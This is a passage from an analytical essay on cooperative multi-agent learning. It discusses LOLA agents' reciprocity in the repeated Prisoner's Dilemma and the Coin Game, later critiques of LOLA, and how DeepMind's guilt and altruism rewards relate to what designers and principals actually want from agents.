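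The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this can produce cooperation. As in Clifton's version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The partner always gains 1 point in the current round by defecting, and always gets 2 points more when the agent cooperates than when it defects. Suppose the agent is more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects. If the partner values the next round at 96 per cent of the current one, it does better to cooperate once that difference in probability exceeds about 52 percentage points (1 ÷ (2 × 0.96)). The agent also gains 2 points from each round in which its partner cooperates, so it has a selfish reason to reward cooperation and punish defection.

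In the experiments, LOLA agents played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 a round, compared with −1.98 for ordinary learners. Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA agents with ordinary learners. The first number in each cell of the table is the score of the agent on the left.

| Agent | Against an ordinary learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
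| Ordinary learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

A principal does better with the LOLA agent, whichever design the other side uses. Even the selfish ordinary learner gains from meeting a LOLA agent, although it gains less than the LOLA agent does. The choice between these two designs is therefore not a Prisoner's Dilemma for the principals, unlike the choice between selfish agents and agents that maximise the sum.

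These partners were all learning, so they could respond to incentives. Against a partner that always defects, an agent playing tit-for-tat would get −3 in the first round and −2 afterwards, or about −2.04 on average with the same discounting. That is only slightly worse than defecting from the start. Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit a LOLA agent.

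In its basic form, the method also needs access to the other agent's internal parameters. In the Coin Game, about 80 per cent of the coins collected by LOLA agents with this access were their own colour. When the agents had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour, the share fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected of agents that pick up every coin.

Later researchers accepted LOLA's main result but criticised its assumption about how the other agent learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *COLA* (2022), however, describes LOLA agents' behaviour as "arrogant", because each assumes that it can shape the other's learning without having to adapt in turn, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. *LOQA*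 (2024) lists several methods designed to fix such faults, including one that drops the assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner.

### Aims given in words

Designers of language-model agents can state an agent's aim in its instructions, which makes the aim easier to separate from the agent's ability to cooperate. The pricing experiments described earlier come close to separating the two, since the agents kept prices high together without being told to care about the other seller. But those experiments don't show how the agents would treat a partner if they were told to value its welfare.

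### From the reward to the designer's aim

The guilty and altruistic agents suggest that the DeepMind authors may have wanted agents to care about everyone, and their measures of success partly support this. They counted total points, equality and the state of the shared resource, which are what a planner would look at. McKee and colleagues called giving agents preferences like guilt and altruism a promising way to foster "positive human-agent interdependence". The Facebook pair and the LOLA group also reported what an agent earned for its own side.

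But the purpose Hughes and colleagues gave in an appendix was mainly scientific. They wanted to learn which individual tendencies lead people to cooperate in groups, and to build agents with the same tendencies, hoping the agents would handle complex situations as people do. They rejected the most obvious prosocial reward, the group's total, partly because it would assume the altruism whose emergence they wanted to study. They also had practical reasons: an agent may not have access to everyone's rewards, and training on a group reward makes it hard to work out which part of it each agent's actions produced.

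Another of their experiments suggests that guilt and envy worked partly as a training aid. In both games, selfish behaviour brings an immediate benefit but does its damage later, so a learner struggles to connect the two. The added reward gives an immediate signal. When the researchers delayed it, the improvement disappeared, even though the agents still received a reward that depended on inequality.

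A reward added to help an agent learn can still change what the trained agent does. The guilty agents gave away their own apples when they had nothing to gain from it, and a person who deployed one would lose those apples whatever its designers had intended. If the added reward is meant only to make learning easier, the designers would need to remove it later and check that the agent had stopped making these gifts.

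*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same people, makes the research purpose clearer. It used agents with different target divisions to produce a variety of partners. Training an agent to respond as well as possible to these partners helped it deal with unfamiliar ones in some situations. The social preferences were useful because they made the training partners more varied, and the agent that learned from them could in theory be loyal to a single principal.

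The other experiments show that what an agent is rewarded for can differ from what its designers want to achieve. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained an agent to care about its partner so that the agent's own side would earn more. Foerster and colleagues trained agents on selfish rewards, but warned that failing to develop learning methods that produce reciprocity would be disastrous for society. Their motive was at least as public-spirited as that of the researchers who trained altruistic agents.

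The dates also suggest that the DeepMind researchers did not change their minds. McKee's paper appeared in February 2020, a few months before the workshop call and in the same year as the report that took agents' preferences as given. McKee, Hughes and Leibo worked on the report and on all three of these social-preference studies, the last of which came out more than two years after the report. They evidently saw no conflict between changing agents' preferences in an experiment and leaving preferences out of the definition of a field. This supports reading the sentence in Dafoe and colleagues as a division of labour rather than a rule against prosocial agents.

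Clifton's agenda matches the experiments it used more closely than the later report matches the DeepMind experiments. Both Clifton's agenda and its experiments make cooperation conditional. The DeepMind experiments show that groups with suitable social preferences can cooperate, but the later report describes principals with separate interests, and the experiments did not test whether any one of those principals would choose an agent with such preferences.
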